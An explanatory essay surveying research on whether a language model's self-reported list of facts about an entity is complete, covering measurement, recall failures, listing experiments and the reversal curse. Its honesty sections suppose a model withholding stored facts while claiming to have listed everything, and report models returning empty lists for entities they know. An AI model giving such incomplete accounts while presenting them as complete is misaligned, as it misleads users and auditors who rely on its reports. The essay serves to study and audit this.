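# Checking whether a language model's account of what it knows about a person, organisation or topic is complete

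## What would a complete account of an entity be?

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its developers train it on an enormous amount of text by adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until it predicts well how that text continues. In the process it learns facts about people, firms, places and fields of study, and it can later reproduce many of them without looking anything up. A user can name a person, ask for everything the model knows about them, and get a list.

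It is hard to tell whether that list leaves anything out. The list is the model's account of an entity, meaning a person, organisation or topic, and is a kind of self-report. An account is complete if it contains every fact about the entity that the weights hold. With an ordinary database, we could check this by counting the rows and comparing them with the printout, but a language model has no rows because of how it acquires facts.

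### How facts get into the weights

A model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During training, it predicts each token in a sentence such as "Edda Varnholt took her doctorate in Graz" from the tokens before it. The training procedure then adjusts the weights to make the correct token slightly more probable next time. After training on enough differently worded sentences that link Varnholt to Graz, the model has stored the fact, meaning that it can answer a question about her doctorate that was not in its training data.

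Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, tracked how small models learned facts from biographies of invented people. Each person had six attributes: birth date, birthplace, university, subject, employer and city of residence. The models first learned how common the values were overall, such as which cities came up often. Their progress then stalled, for a period that grew almost in proportion to the number of people, before they began to connect individuals with their own attributes.

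The same paper describes how a trained model retrieves such a fact, drawing on earlier work. An early attention layer (attention carries information from one token to another) combines "Edda" and "Varnholt" into a single pattern of numbers. Feed-forward layers, which process each position separately, then act much like a key-value store, taking the pattern as a key and returning information associated with her. A late attention layer selects the information needed to continue the sentence, which is a city if the text so far ends in "took her doctorate in". The model produces facts one at a time, in response to particular inputs. It has no single entry on Varnholt that could be printed out, and nobody can directly list what every possible input would produce.

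Suppose a developer has taught a model exactly 20 facts about Varnholt, an invented chemist, and the model has stored 16 of them. Such losses are ordinary, and Zucchet and colleagues describe training as lossy compression. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) notes that facts texts seldom mention often remain unknown to a model. Models can also forget facts they have learned. The test model in *LMEnt* (2025) kept learning and forgetting facts during training, and when Zucchet and colleagues trained their models on new people, this quickly damaged what the weights stored about the earlier ones. Some tests of what models know still count anything in Wikipedia as known, because developers usually train on it. *A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) warns that the model may not know some of those facts.

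### Two fractions

The model's account of Varnholt makes ten statements. Eight of them are stored facts and two are inventions, say a medal she never won and a co-author who does not exist. Two fractions describe the result:

completeness = stored facts stated ÷ all stored facts = 8 ÷ 16 = 50%

accuracy = stored facts stated ÷ all statements made = 8 ÷ 10 = 80%

The same eight facts are only 40% of the 20 taught. Someone who has only the teaching material will compute this lower figure and count twelve omissions, even though the model had not retained four of the omitted facts.

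Neither fraction is very useful alone, because one can be high while the other is low. A model that listed 100 statements about Varnholt, including all 16 stored facts, would give a complete account with an accuracy of 16%. If it stated only one stored fact, its account would be perfectly accurate but about 6% complete.

Researchers who evaluate long answers already use a similar pair of fractions, with a different denominator. In *Beyond Precision*, Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026) break an answer into single claims and collect reference facts from documents on the same subject. Their first measure, precision, is the share of claims that the documents support. They argue that precision alone misses whatever an answer omits. Their second measure, recall, is the share of reference facts that the answer covers. "Coverage" is a safer name for it, because "recall" is a term from search engines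 that has nothing to do with remembering.

In *Beyond Questions*, Giordano and Razniewski (2026) report the largest test of this kind on accounts of entities. They asked 20 models for all the facts they knew about each of 500 entities, drawn at random from a pool of 10,000, and checked the replies against Wikipedia and up to 20 web documents per entity. The highest precision was 92.8%, from a small model that covered only 8.9% of the reference facts. The best coverage was 34.9%, from Gemini 3 Flash, with a precision of 64.0%.

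The 34.9% figure does not measure completeness. It corresponds to the 40% in the Varnholt example, or to something looser still, since nobody knows which of those web pages the model was trained on. The reference list is also incomplete. Giordano and Razniewski found that their 20-document collections contained 55% of the information in 50 documents and 41% of that in 200. A model could therefore state a fact it has stored and get no credit because the fact is in document 150.

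A web check tests whether a statement is true, or at least documented, whereas a statement is accurate in the sense above if it comes out of the store. The two usually agree, but a model can store a falsehood that appeared often in its training data, and it can guess a true fact that it never stored. *GPTKB Studio* (Giordano, Hu and Razniewski, 2026) presents a tool that extracts whole collections of statements from a model, and it deliberately includes false beliefs because its purpose is to inspect what the model believes. The difference does not arise for Varnholt, since the developer taught only true facts. It can matter a good deal for a real person, because a complete account of that person includes any false allegation the model has stored.

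A smaller problem is that facts can be counted in different ways. "Born in Linz in 1961" may be one fact or two, and the choice changes the percentages. Facts also differ in importance. Jafari and colleagues had a language model rate each reference fact for relevance to the question and centrality to the topic, then weighted coverage by those ratings. The models they tested did better on the important facts than on the full set. This weighting suits a biography, but a person who wants to find out what a model knows about them might prefer something like the reverse. Their home address would be peripheral in most biographies, but it is probably the fact they would most want to see listed.

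### What a tester can see

To produce an answer, a model computes a probability for every possible next token. Software then samples one, meaning it picks at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so an answer of two tokens with probabilities 0.5 and 0.4 comes up about once in five attempts. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the choice favours likelier tokens, and at zero the software always takes the likeliest one. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* describes stored facts that never appear in answers at temperature zero but do appear under random sampling.

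An account is thus one of many that the same weights could have produced. Giordano and Razniewski (2025), in *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization*, measured how much such accounts differ. They asked GPT-4.1-mini for everything it knew about a starting entity, then about each entity named in the reply, and so on until nothing new appeared. Ten runs on ancient Babylon, all at temperature zero, each produced around 1,670 named entities, but the names often differed. On average, two runs shared 33% of the names that appeared in either, and the most consistent of the three topics reached 51%. Some of the mismatch came from wording, such as "Marduk Temple" in one run and "Temple of Marduk" in another. Even after allowing for close variants, only 58% of the Babylon entities had a match in another run.

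Whether a model stops by itself is no better as a sign that its account is complete. GPT-4.1-mini finished its Babylon runs after about 11,700 statements. Llama 4 Scout had produced 2.5 million after 96 hours, most of them invented, and was still running when the researchers stopped it.

As a language model works from a question to an answer, each layer computes long lists of numbers, called internal states or activations, and passes them on. People can't read these numbers directly, but a researcher can train a probe, a small classifier that takes them as input and predicts, for example, whether a proposed answer is correct. Probes sometimes detect knowledge that doesn't show up in the model's output probabilities, which researchers call hidden knowledge.

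The checks a tester can run depend on their access to the model. With black-box access, a tester sends inputs and reads outputs. White-box access, as described in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026), adds full activations, the gradients that show how the output depends on each weight, and the freedom to retrain the model toward a goal the tester chooses. The paper places a grey-box level between the two, where the tester sees token probabilities or some of the activations and can retrain the model on custom data. For the Varnholt account, a black-box tester can repeat the request, rephrase it, or ask about her employer directly. A white-box tester can also run a probe on "Varnholt works for" followed by each of a hundred company names.

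Charnock and colleagues want deeper access for testing dangerous capabilities, and one of their reasons applies equally to checking whether an account is complete. There are too many possible inputs for sampling to cover efficiently, so results depend on which techniques the tester happens to try. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), outsiders often get only black-box access, at the developer's discretion.

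### A ceiling that only comes down

Completeness is the fraction of the facts a model has stored about an entity that its account includes. A tester can find the numerator by checking whether the model has stored each statement in the account. The denominator is harder to find, and the first difficulty is deciding what should count as stored.

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, test whether a model has stored a fact, using only black-box access. They gave models a Wikipedia passage cut off just before the fact and sampled eight continuations. They counted the fact as stored if more than half of the gradable continuations had it right. They also gave each model a second chance, with the same passage followed by a direct question. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define a model's knowledge of a fact as the share of plausible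 wrong answers that it scores below the right one. If a model scores Graz, where Varnholt took her doctorate, above nine of ten wrong cities, its knowledge of that fact is 0.9. The scores for the cities can come from token probabilities or from a probe.

These tests can disagree about a given fact, and there is evidence that a model can rely on different components to recall the same fact in different forms of question. In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) searched four models and consistently found small sets of components on which a single fact depends in a single form of question. In one model, with facts about the official languages of countries, switching off such a set cut accuracy on the targeted form by 29% to 89%, while accuracy on the same fact in other forms fell by at most 8%. A tester who asks in only one form will therefore undercount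 the facts a model stores. It seems best to count a fact as stored if any sound test can show it.

Each of these tests starts from a fact the tester already has in mind. Giordano, Hu and Razniewski make this complaint about benchmarks in general, which reveal only what "somebody thought to ask about". Open-ended requests avoid that limit, but their wording affects what the model produces, so the three call the result of any extraction a lower bound on what a model holds. In their own demonstration, Gemma 4 26B produced 51,200 statements about San Francisco in English and 63,900 in Spanish. Some of the surplus may be error or repetition, but the English run alone would have given no sign that the same model could produce a longer list.

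A lower bound on the number of stored facts gives an upper bound on completeness. Suppose a tester does not have the list of 20 and starts from the eight stored facts in the Varnholt account. Direct questions reveal two more, and a recognition test, in which the model picks the right answer from several options, reveals another two. The tester has now found 12 stored facts, so the account is at most 8 ÷ 12, or 67%, complete. Finding more stored facts would lower this upper bound.

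| Stored facts found by all methods | Highest possible completeness of the account |
|---|---|
| 8 | 100% |
| 10 | 80% |
| 12 | 67% |
| 14 | 57% |
| 16 | 50% |

The last row is the true value, but a tester who reached it could not know that, because the table would look the same if the model had stored 30 facts. Only a list of what the model was taught can set a minimum for completeness. A model taught 20 facts about an invented chemist cannot have stored more than 20, so the account is at least 40% complete. That is why Prato, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know How Much They Know?*, trained models on the diaries of invented people before asking for every entry. No such list exists for a real person, so a tester cannot set that minimum.

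The ceiling is also accurate only if every fact counted is one the model has stored. A model that has stored nothing will still answer a four-option question correctly a quarter of the time. If one of Varnholt's 12 facts was a lucky guess, the count should be 11 and the ceiling 73%. Repeating the question with the options shuffled, and asking the same question about people absent from the model's training data, help to identify such guesses.

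Even a careful search that finds nothing new can't prove that an account is complete. If a fact appears in 1% of samples, a tester who draws 100 samples has about a 37% chance of missing it (0.99 multiplied by itself a hundred times). In 9% of the questions that Gekhman and colleagues put to three open models, a probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong candidate, although the model had not produced it once in 1,000 samples. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues more generally that there is no principled way to tell whether elicitation, the work of drawing out what a model can do, has reached the best possible result. One of its examples is a set of cybersecurity tests whose results had understated a model's ability. Another team then changed the software around the same model, and it exploited 71% of the test vulnerabilities at the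 first attempt. The same reasoning applies to stored facts. When the search for Varnholt's facts stalls at 12, the tester has learned something about the methods tried so far, and perhaps that any remaining facts are hard to reach.

### Three reasons for a gap

The account omits Varnholt's employer. The model may have stored this fact but be unable to recall it without a cue, or it may be able to recall the fact but withhold it. It may also never have stored the fact, in which case the omission lowers the 40% figure but does not affect the account's completeness.

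Even strong models often fail to recall facts they have stored. Calderon and colleagues found that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the Wikipedia facts in their test, yet could not recall 25% to 33% of the facts without first writing out their reasoning. The standard was strict, since a model had to answer four differently worded questions about each fact, two of them in reverse. A looser standard would shrink the gap. Recognition is easier than recall. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) taught invented facts to eight models and found that the models could tell a right answer from a wrong one before they could supply the right one. A model at that stage would leave Varnholt's employer out of its account but still confirm the company's name if asked.

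Training that makes a model cautious about private individuals would be enough to make it withhold what it knows, without any motive. In the *Beyond Questions* tests, GPT-5.4 returned an empty list for 32 of 100 people and for no more than 16 of 100 entities in any other category, which Giordano and Razniewski take as a sign of deliberate abstention. This evidence is suggestive at best. They had told the models to return an empty list for unknown subjects, so a model that knew nothing about a person should also have returned one, and the people in the sample may have been more obscure than the places and events. The results for Claude Opus 4.6 are better evidence that a model can return an empty list for an entity it knows something about. It returned empty lists for 90 of 500 entities at its lowest reasoning setting and 15 at its highest, with the same weights throughout. Precision fell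 from 85.3% to 76.9% between those settings, so not everything that filled those lists was a stored fact.

A full list can also mislead, because a model may make statements about an entity that does not exist. Giordano and Razniewski also asked about 100 such entities, for which the only correct account is an empty one. GPT-5.4 made statements about 22 of them, and Llama 4 Scout made statements about 91. This behaviour may begin when a model starts to learn about individuals. In experiments by Zucchet and colleagues, small models started to make confident predictions about people absent from the training set at the same stage of training as they started to learn about the people in it.

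What a gap means to the person asking depends on why it is there. People who want to know what a model stores about them, a request that privacy law supports in some places, need to hear about facts the model failed to recall as much as those it withheld, because either kind may come out later under a different question. Gekhman and colleagues identify this as a safety risk, since undisclosed knowledge can surface unexpectedly and reveal sensitive information. Developers who have tried to delete a fact by unlearning, further training meant to remove it, hope that the model's silence means the fact is no longer stored. But the model's account would omit Varnholt's employer whether the deletion had worked or the model had merely stopped mentioning the company.

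To judge whether a model is honest, an auditor needs to know whether it lacked a missing fact or withheld it. Li and colleagues define an honest model as one that recognises what it does and does not know and expresses that knowledge faithfully. If the model never stored the employer, leaving it out breaches neither condition. If it withheld the employer while claiming to have listed everything, its account was false. An auditor who has only the ten statements cannot tell which of these happened.

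## Can a model list everything it was taught when the full list is known?

For the invented diarists of Prato and colleagues, the full list is known, so the researchers could check a model's answer line by line.

### The diary test

Each entry has a title, made up of the diarist's name and the entry's number, followed by one to eight lines. Each line states one attribute of the day, such as the weather or the diarist's mood. There are eight attributes, each with two possible values (the weather, for example, is sunny or rainy). Each diarist wrote between one and eight entries. Every entry was a separate document in the training set, and no entry mentioned how many others there were.

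To teach the listing task, the training set also included, for 90% of the diarists, a question asking for all of that person's entries in order, with the full answer. The researchers held back the questions about the other 10%, using half of them to decide when to stop training and half for the final test. A model had therefore been trained on every entry by a test diarist, but never on those entries listed together. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the diary exactly.

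The researchers first trained the models on the diaries, then on the questions. The models forgot the diaries and learned the example answers too narrowly to generalise, so the researchers mixed the diaries and questions together in training.

They made datasets ranging from 1,000 to 64,000 diarists. The largest dataset held 288,000 entries and 57,600 worked answers. They tested three families of openly available models: OPT from Meta, Pythia from the research group EleutherAI, and Flan-T5 from Google. The smallest model had 7 million weights and the largest about 2.8 billion.

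### Right entries, wrong number

Small models tended to return a seemingly random number of entries. Some answers stopped early and others included invented entries. Larger models returned the right number if the dataset was large enough, but the model size needed varied greatly between families. OPT did well at 125 million weights, while Flan-T5 began to improve only at 783 million, and only on the two largest datasets used for it.

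The paper gives exact scores for three small models trained on 32,000 diarists. The researchers trained each model twice, once starting from its published weights and once from random weights, which hold no knowledge.

| Model | Correct, from published weights | Correct, from random weights |
|---|---|---|
| OPT, 125 million weights | 91.94% | 82.19% |
| Pythia, 70 million | 21.56% | 45.50% |
| Flan-T5 Small, 77 million | 13.12% | 12.06% |

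The Flan-T5 scores are close to what a model would get by guessing only the number of entries. The test set had equal numbers of diarists with each number of entries from one to eight, so a model that reproduced every entry perfectly but guessed how many to list would be right one time in eight, or 12.5%. A model that also guessed the contents would score close to zero, since an average diary contains about 20 lines. Flan-T5 Small seems to have learned everything about the diaries except how many entries each one had.

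Prato and colleagues also found that the entries that large enough models returned were mostly free of errors, and that long entries were no more likely to contain a mistake than short ones. They report that the models that failed the test had memorised their training documents, so an answer that stopped too soon probably left out stored facts.

Exact matching gives a score of zero both to an answer that omits items and to one that adds false items, so the score doesn't show which error the model made. Suppose a model has stored all six of a diarist's entries. If it returns just four of them, its account is 67% complete and 100% accurate. If it returns all six and invents two more, its account is 100% complete and 75% accurate.

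The models that the researchers trained on 8,000 diarists were no less accurate at listing long diaries than short ones. If a model had a 5% chance of getting each entry wrong, it would list 95% of one-entry diaries correctly but only 66% of eight-entry diaries. Accuracy probably held steady because errors in the text of an entry were rare, so extra entries added little risk, and the decision about where to stop came up only once per answer. Each number of entries was also equally common in training. Prato and colleagues suspect that accuracy would fall if diaries were much longer. Eight short entries are very little to know about a person, and the results don't show how accurate a model would be with eight hundred.

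### Why scattered entries are harder

The researchers repeated the experiment after merging each diarist's entries into a single document. Flan-T5 models of all sizes became nearly perfect, including the one that had scored at the level of guessing. Every model in the other two families also improved greatly, although not to perfection.

Training on a merged diary gives a model direct practice at listing the entries, because it learns to predict the second entry after the first and to end the text after the last. When the entries are separate documents, nothing the model reads about a test diarist contains either step. It must learn from worked answers about other diarists how to list separately learned entries when given a name, and then do the same for a diarist whose list it has never seen.

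*EpiK-Eval* (Prato, Huang and colleagues, 2023) had already proposed a similar explanation. Training rewards a model for predicting words from earlier words in the same text. If one document does not help to predict another, training does little to teach the model that they belong together. This explanation is plausible, but the diary experiment does not prove it, and the researchers who ran the experiment still call the cause unclear. Merging the documents put the information in one text, but it also made that text word for word the correct answer, so a model could succeed by reciting it from memory without combining anything.

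The 2023 experiment used 1,800 short stories, which the researchers either kept whole or cut into 6,800 single sentences. Models trained on the separate sentences recalled the stories much less reliably and invented more of what they wrote than models trained on whole stories, but the two groups did not differ noticeably in how many sentences they produced. This may be because the title of every fragment gave the total, as in "Part 2/3". In the diary experiment, the titles gave no total, and the main error was in the number of entries.

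Prato and colleagues estimated from the stories that a model would need 172 billion weights to do as well on scattered sentences as an 80-million-weight model did on whole stories. A 125-million-weight model later succeeded on scattered diaries, so that estimate looks far too high, at least for simple lists. The number of worked answers used in training may explain much of the difference. The story benchmark had about a hundred for each of its 18 kinds of question, whereas the OPT model that scored 92% was trained on 28,800 for a single kind.

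### Do the models "know how much they know"?

Prato and colleagues conclude that sufficiently large models "know how much they know" about the diarists, since otherwise they would return too few entries or too many. The models could not have memorised the answers, because they were not trained on the test diarists' lists. A model that reliably stops after six entries for one diarist and after two for another must be using something it learned about each of them.

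It is less clear that a model gains this ability just by storing the facts. The OPT model that started from random weights had read only diaries and worked answers, yet it listed 82% of the test diaries perfectly, so it must have learned the skill from the exercise. Flan-T5 Small went through the same exercise and did not learn the skill, although it was very good at memorising documents. The improvement on larger datasets cannot be attributed to knowledge alone, because those datasets also gave more practice, with 894 worked answers in the smallest and 57,600 in the largest. A developer could not easily give a general-purpose model the same practice on real people, because the correct answers would have to list what the model has stored about them, which nobody knows.

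The numbering helps too. A model that has linked a diarist's name to "Entry 6" and to nothing higher has, in effect, stored the length of the list. To stop at the right place, it may only need to look up that length, without searching everything else it has stored about the diarist. The facts about Edda Varnholt, like facts about real people, are not numbered.

Prato and colleagues also gave OPT and Pythia models a question and part of an answer. If the partial answer began with the second entry, the models continued with the third and fourth. If it skipped an entry, they continued from the later one. But when it gave the last entry followed by the first, they continued with the second and third, then eventually left some entries out. The models seem to have been following a numbered sequence, and changing its order was enough to make them omit entries.

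When a list has no numbers, a model needs another way to keep track of which items it has given. Yan and Jia (2025), in *Promote, Suppress, Iterate*, examined how two models with 7 and 8 billion weights name three cities in a country, three songs by an artist or three films with an actor. At each step, the models' feed-forward layers raised the scores of all three answers, including any already given. Later layers then lowered the scores of the answers already in the text. This explains how a model can avoid repeating itself without keeping a separate checklist. Because every list in the study had exactly three items, the results don't explain how a model detects that no items are left.

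The diary test had several limits, which the researchers acknowledge. They had to train the models on the same documents many times, and they did not check whether the models could still do anything else afterwards. They would have preferred to add the diaries to the original training text of a much larger model and make listing one of many tasks in its later training, but they lacked the computing power. Even if that experiment succeeded, it would not settle whether stopping at the right point is a form of introspection.

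### Larger models and real lists

Later studies have tested much larger models on lists drawn from real text, but they lack the main advantage of the diaries, a known list of what each model was taught.

In *ListQA*, Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran (2026) wrote 9,045 questions whose answers are short lists from Wikipedia tables, such as the films that won a particular award between two given years. They tested 34 models on these questions without access to documents. They scored each answer by F1, an average of precision and coverage that is low if either one is low. The best result without extended reasoning was 36.5%, from GPT-5.4. The best overall was 60.7%, from Gemini 3.1 Pro, which reasons before answering. Switching on reasoning in eight other models added 3 to 9 points, so reasoning alone does not account for the difference.

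These scores are far below OPT's 92% on the diaries, even though the models are much larger and exact matching is a harsher standard than F1. The models can compile a list when given the facts. When Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran supplied the relevant Wikipedia page to nine of the models, their scores rose by 34 to 65 points, with Claude Opus 4.6 rising from 34.6% to 84.7%. They conclude that missing knowledge is the main obstacle, but their evidence doesn't establish this, because the page supplies both facts a model never stored and facts it stored but failed to recall. Calderon and colleagues found many such recall failures in frontier models.

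Here too, length made little difference, with models scoring only about 1 to 3 points lower on lists of four or more items than on lists of three. But the lists were again short, and the instructions told the models to expect between three and ten items, which made it easier to judge when to stop than if they had simply been asked for everything. Some models still stopped too soon. Gemma 4 31B gave only one or two items for 29% of the questions, and for 12% when it reasoned first.

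Real facts also differ from diary entries in how often they appear in a model's training data. Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Blind Men and the Elephant*, collected 1,094 questions to which different web pages give two conflicting answers, such as two dates for Mother Teresa's birth. Kimi K3, the best of 32 models, gave both answers 52% of the time and only one 45% of the time, and rarely gave neither. From the smallest to the largest Qwen3.5 model, the share of questions with at least one correct answer rose from 19% to 92%, but the share with both reached only 32%.

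Pan and colleagues then counted how many documents in a public web collection supported each answer. Models gave both answers more often when more documents supported the rarer one. The count only approximates what each model read in training. A model may also have stored both dates and given only the one it judged correct, which would be a reasonable reply to many users but still an incomplete account. Even so, the pattern suggests a weakness that the diary test could not reveal, since every diary entry appeared as one document. An account of a real person may be most likely to omit facts that only a few pages mention.

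Models have trouble listing items even when they don't need to recall them from memory. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, showed models a list of 15 words and a simple rule, such as containing a double letter. The models either judged the words one at a time or wrote out all the words that fitted the rule. Across Qwen2.5 models from 3 to 72 billion weights, the F1 score for judging rose from 0.60 to 0.77, while the score for listing rose from 0.26 to 0.48. Some of the smaller models' errors were words that were not on the list, but the most common error was leaving out words that fitted.

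Reasoning works well for problems like these. It cut GPT-5.1's gap between judging and listing from 0.26 to almost nothing. Chen and colleagues found that reasoning closed the gap where a short rule defines the list, since a model can then go through the candidates one by one. No rule generates the facts of a person's life, so reasoning may not work for an account of Varnholt.

Asking a model to review a finished list doesn't reliably fix this either. Chen and colleagues planted errors in lists and had models look for them. After adjusting for false alarms on correct lists, the models caught about 30% of the items that did not belong and 9% of the omissions, though the margin of error for omissions includes zero. Omissions are harder to catch because the model has to come up with the missing item itself, whereas a wrong item is already on the page.

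## Why does a willing model leave out facts it has stored?

A model can leave out a fact it has stored because it fails to recall that fact, even if nothing in its training discourages stating it. Calderon and colleagues measured how often this happens by testing storage and recall separately.

### Two tests for each fact

The WikiProfile benchmark contains 2,150 facts from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles, with ten questions for each fact. One fact comes from the article on Love and Money, a Scottish band that three former members of Friends Again formed with the bassist Bobby Paterson.

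| What the questions test | Number | For the Love and Money fact |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | 2 | The article's opening, cut off just before Paterson's name; nearly the same opening, followed by a question about the bassist |
| Recall | 4 | Who the bassist was, in two wordings; which band Paterson formed, in two wordings |
| Recognition | 4 | The same four questions, each with four answers to choose from |

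The storage questions recreate the context in which the model probably learned the fact. The recall questions give only enough detail to have a single right answer. The model answered each question eight times and passed if more than half of its gradable answers were right. A fact counted as stored if the model passed at least one storage question, and as recalled if it passed all four recall questions.

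They tested 13 models with and without thinking (text a model writes to work towards an answer before giving it). They left thinking out of the storage test because a model might use it to work out a fact it had never stored. They used more than four million answers to sort each fact into one of five states. Here are the percentages for four of the models.

| State of the fact | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Gemma 3, 27 billion weights | Gemma 3, 1 billion |
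|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored, recalled directly | 72.2 | 61.6 | 36.2 | 0.9 |
| Stored, recalled only with thinking | 14.9 | 21.5 | 8.6 | 0.5 |
| Stored, not recalled even with thinking | 10.9 | 12.2 | 31.6 | 13.0 |
| Not stored, but answered with thinking | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Not stored, not answered | 1.6 | 4.0 | 23.1 | 85.2 |

Adding the second and third rows gives the share of facts that a model had stored but could not recall directly, which was 26% for Gemini 3 Pro and 34% for GPT-5 (the paper's introduction gives a range of 25% to 33%). With thinking, they still missed 11% and 12%. The larger of the two Gemma models had stored far more facts than the smaller one, but it also had far more that it couldn't recall, which suggests that size helps more with storage than with recall.

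Part of the gap comes from requiring four passes. GPT-5 recalled 83% of its stored facts when the questions followed the article's order and 74% when they reversed it, but only about 65% in both directions. An account has to state a fact only once, so 65% probably underestimates the share of its stored facts that GPT-5 could include.

### Could the passage give the answer away?

A hundred words about a Scottish band narrow down the possible bassists, so a model might complete the passage by guessing Paterson's name. The test would then record a recall failure even though the model had never stored the name.

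Calderon and colleagues took several precautions against this. They used a language model to reject passages that common sense could complete, such as one that gave the Persian name of the Strait of Hormuz just before the word "Iran". The answer also had to be the only one that fitted, and it could not appear in the passage. These checks cut about 34,000 candidates to 12,000, before further checks on the questions. Drawing eight answers reduced the role of luck, and the strongest models still passed the storage test on nearly all facts when the researchers raised the threshold from half the answers to 99%.

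The higher bar does not rule out an educated guess, since a model can make the same guess eight times. A more direct control would be to run the storage test on invented facts, or on facts from after the models' training, but the paper reports no such test. The smallest Gemma model passed the storage test on only 14% of the facts, so most passages did not give the answer away to just any model. This is some reassurance, but a larger model knows more and would guess better.

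Thinking provides stronger evidence, because the models used it on the bare questions, without the passage. In models trained to think, Calderon and colleagues found that it recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that a model had stored but not recalled directly, but only 5% to 15% of those that had failed the storage test (up to 20% according to one part of the paper). If the storage test had mostly measured guessing, the two groups should have looked more alike. This isn't conclusive, because a fact that is easy to guess from a passage may also be easy to work out by thinking. But the main finding would hold even if a fair number of the facts counted as stored were guesses. If 10 of every 100 facts were guesses, and all ten were among those Gemini 3 Pro had supposedly stored but not recalled, it would still have failed to recall about 16 that it had stored.

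In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) tested a much smaller cue and controlled for guessing. They gave 16 open models the first token of the right answer and let them continue. This corrected between a fifth and a half of each model's errors on answers of two or more tokens. The cue could help a model guess, just as someone told that the host of the 1900 Olympics begins with "P" might guess Paris. So in four of the models, the researchers compared the right first token with a wrong one that began the same type of answer and that the model had rated about equally likely. They used only questions for which the right first token was not among the model's leading candidates. The models continued more confidently from the right token in 60% to 67% of cases, where 50% would mean no difference. This preference is modest, but guessing from the cue alone would not produce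 it.

### Little-known people

Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the most-read fifth of their Wikipedia pages with facts from the least-read fifth. Of every 100 facts from the most-read pages, Gemini 3 Pro recalled about 84 directly, had stored but did not recall 15, and lacked fewer than one. Of every 100 from the least-read pages, it recalled about 60, had stored but did not recall 35, and lacked five or six. Obscurity therefore had little effect on what the model stored but a large effect on what it could recall.

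This suggests that an account of someone with an obscure Wikipedia page will have many gaps, and that most of the missing facts will be in the weights. This is less certain for a private person with only two passing mentions on the web. Those mentions are much rarer in training data than even Wikipedia's least-read pages, because developers are likely to favour Wikipedia as a source. The model may not have stored such facts at all, as happened with obscure facts in the smaller Gemma models. The web disagreements that Pan and colleagues collected involve rarer facts of this kind, but their test can't distinguish answers the model never stored from those it failed to recall.

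### Facts that run the other way

The second pattern, the difference between forward and reverse questions, is known as the reversal curse. A model trained on "A is B" can supply B when given A, but often can't supply A when given B. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) traces this to the direction of training. If a sentence names Paterson's band before it names him, a model that reads from left to right learns to predict his name from the band's, but gets no practice at predicting the band's name from his.

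*Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) used controlled training data and found that models fail to recall facts in reverse because of the word order in their training text, not because they don't understand that one relation is the inverse of another. When the text contained both orders, forward and reverse accuracy became nearly identical.

The direction matters for accounts of little-known people because few of them have a page of their own. Their names tend to appear partway through texts about something else, such as a company's history, a court case or a list of prizewinners. From "The 1998 medal went to Edda Varnholt", a model learns to recall Varnholt when given the medal, but an account of Varnholt requires it to recall the medal when given her name. Her account should therefore be more likely to omit facts the model learned from sentences in which her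 name came last.

It is less clear whether the reverse link is in the weights at all. In the recognition test, reverse questions were easier than forward ones for nine of the 13 models and about equally hard for the other four. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the link is there and that only recall fails. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) present evidence suggesting that even models that overcame the reversal curse through other training methods store the two directions as separate entries. The recognition results could occur without a reverse entry, because a model that sees four band names can go forward from each and check which one leads to Paterson.

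In either case the model has stored the fact in at least one direction. Someone who asks about the band may learn that Paterson was in it, while the model's account of Paterson leaves the band out.

### Why one biography may not be enough

Both patterns fit the explanation Calderon and colleagues favour, that recall remains tied to the conditions in which a model learned a fact. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) had already shown how strong that tie can be in *Physics of Language Models*. They invented 100,000 people and wrote a six-sentence biography for each, with one attribute, such as birth date or employer, in each sentence. They trained a model on the biographies until it could reproduce them almost perfectly, then trained it to answer questions about half the people and tested it on the other half. The results depended on how much the training text varied.

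| Biographies in training | Correct answers about the other half |
|---|---|
| One per person, sentences always in the same order | 9.7% |
| Five per person in different wording, same order | 41% |
| One wording per person, shuffled into five different orders | 70% |
| Five per person in different wording and order | 96.6% |

Even a larger model trained on the single biographies 1,350 times failed on most questions about the other half.

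Allen-Zhu and Li used probes to find out why. When each person had a single biography, the probe could predict a person's employer from the model's internal states only once the model had read up to the employer's name. The model seemed to have linked the employer to the details before it rather than to the person. The model correctly answered 33% of questions about birth dates, which always came straight after the person's name. After the model was trained on varied and shuffled biographies, the probe could predict nearly all six facts as soon as the model had read the person's name.

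A person with one short profile on one website is much like the people with one biography. Copies of that profile on other sites would repeat it without adding variety. A model might continue the profile correctly if given its first half and still answer badly when given only the name. Zucchet and colleagues, who adapted these biographies for their own experiments, also report that models need varied text to gain usable knowledge rather than just memorise the wording.

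Allen-Zhu and Li found two likely reasons why real models do far better than 9.7% on obscure facts. Mixing questions and answers into training from the start raised accuracy on single biographies to 86.6%. Adding people with many varied biographies, whom they call celebrities, also improved answers about people with only one. It seems a model can learn to retrieve facts about some people and then do the same for others.

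Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) isolated this effect in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, using invented countries and their capitals. They first trained one copy of a small model on facts written only as statements, such as "The capital of A is B", and another copy on the same facts in five forms, including questions and short labelled entries. They then trained both copies identically on new capitals, written only as statements, and both could complete those statements almost perfectly. But when the request looked like an item in a list, "- Capital of X:", a form neither copy had seen in training, the first was right 0% of the time and the second 97.7%.

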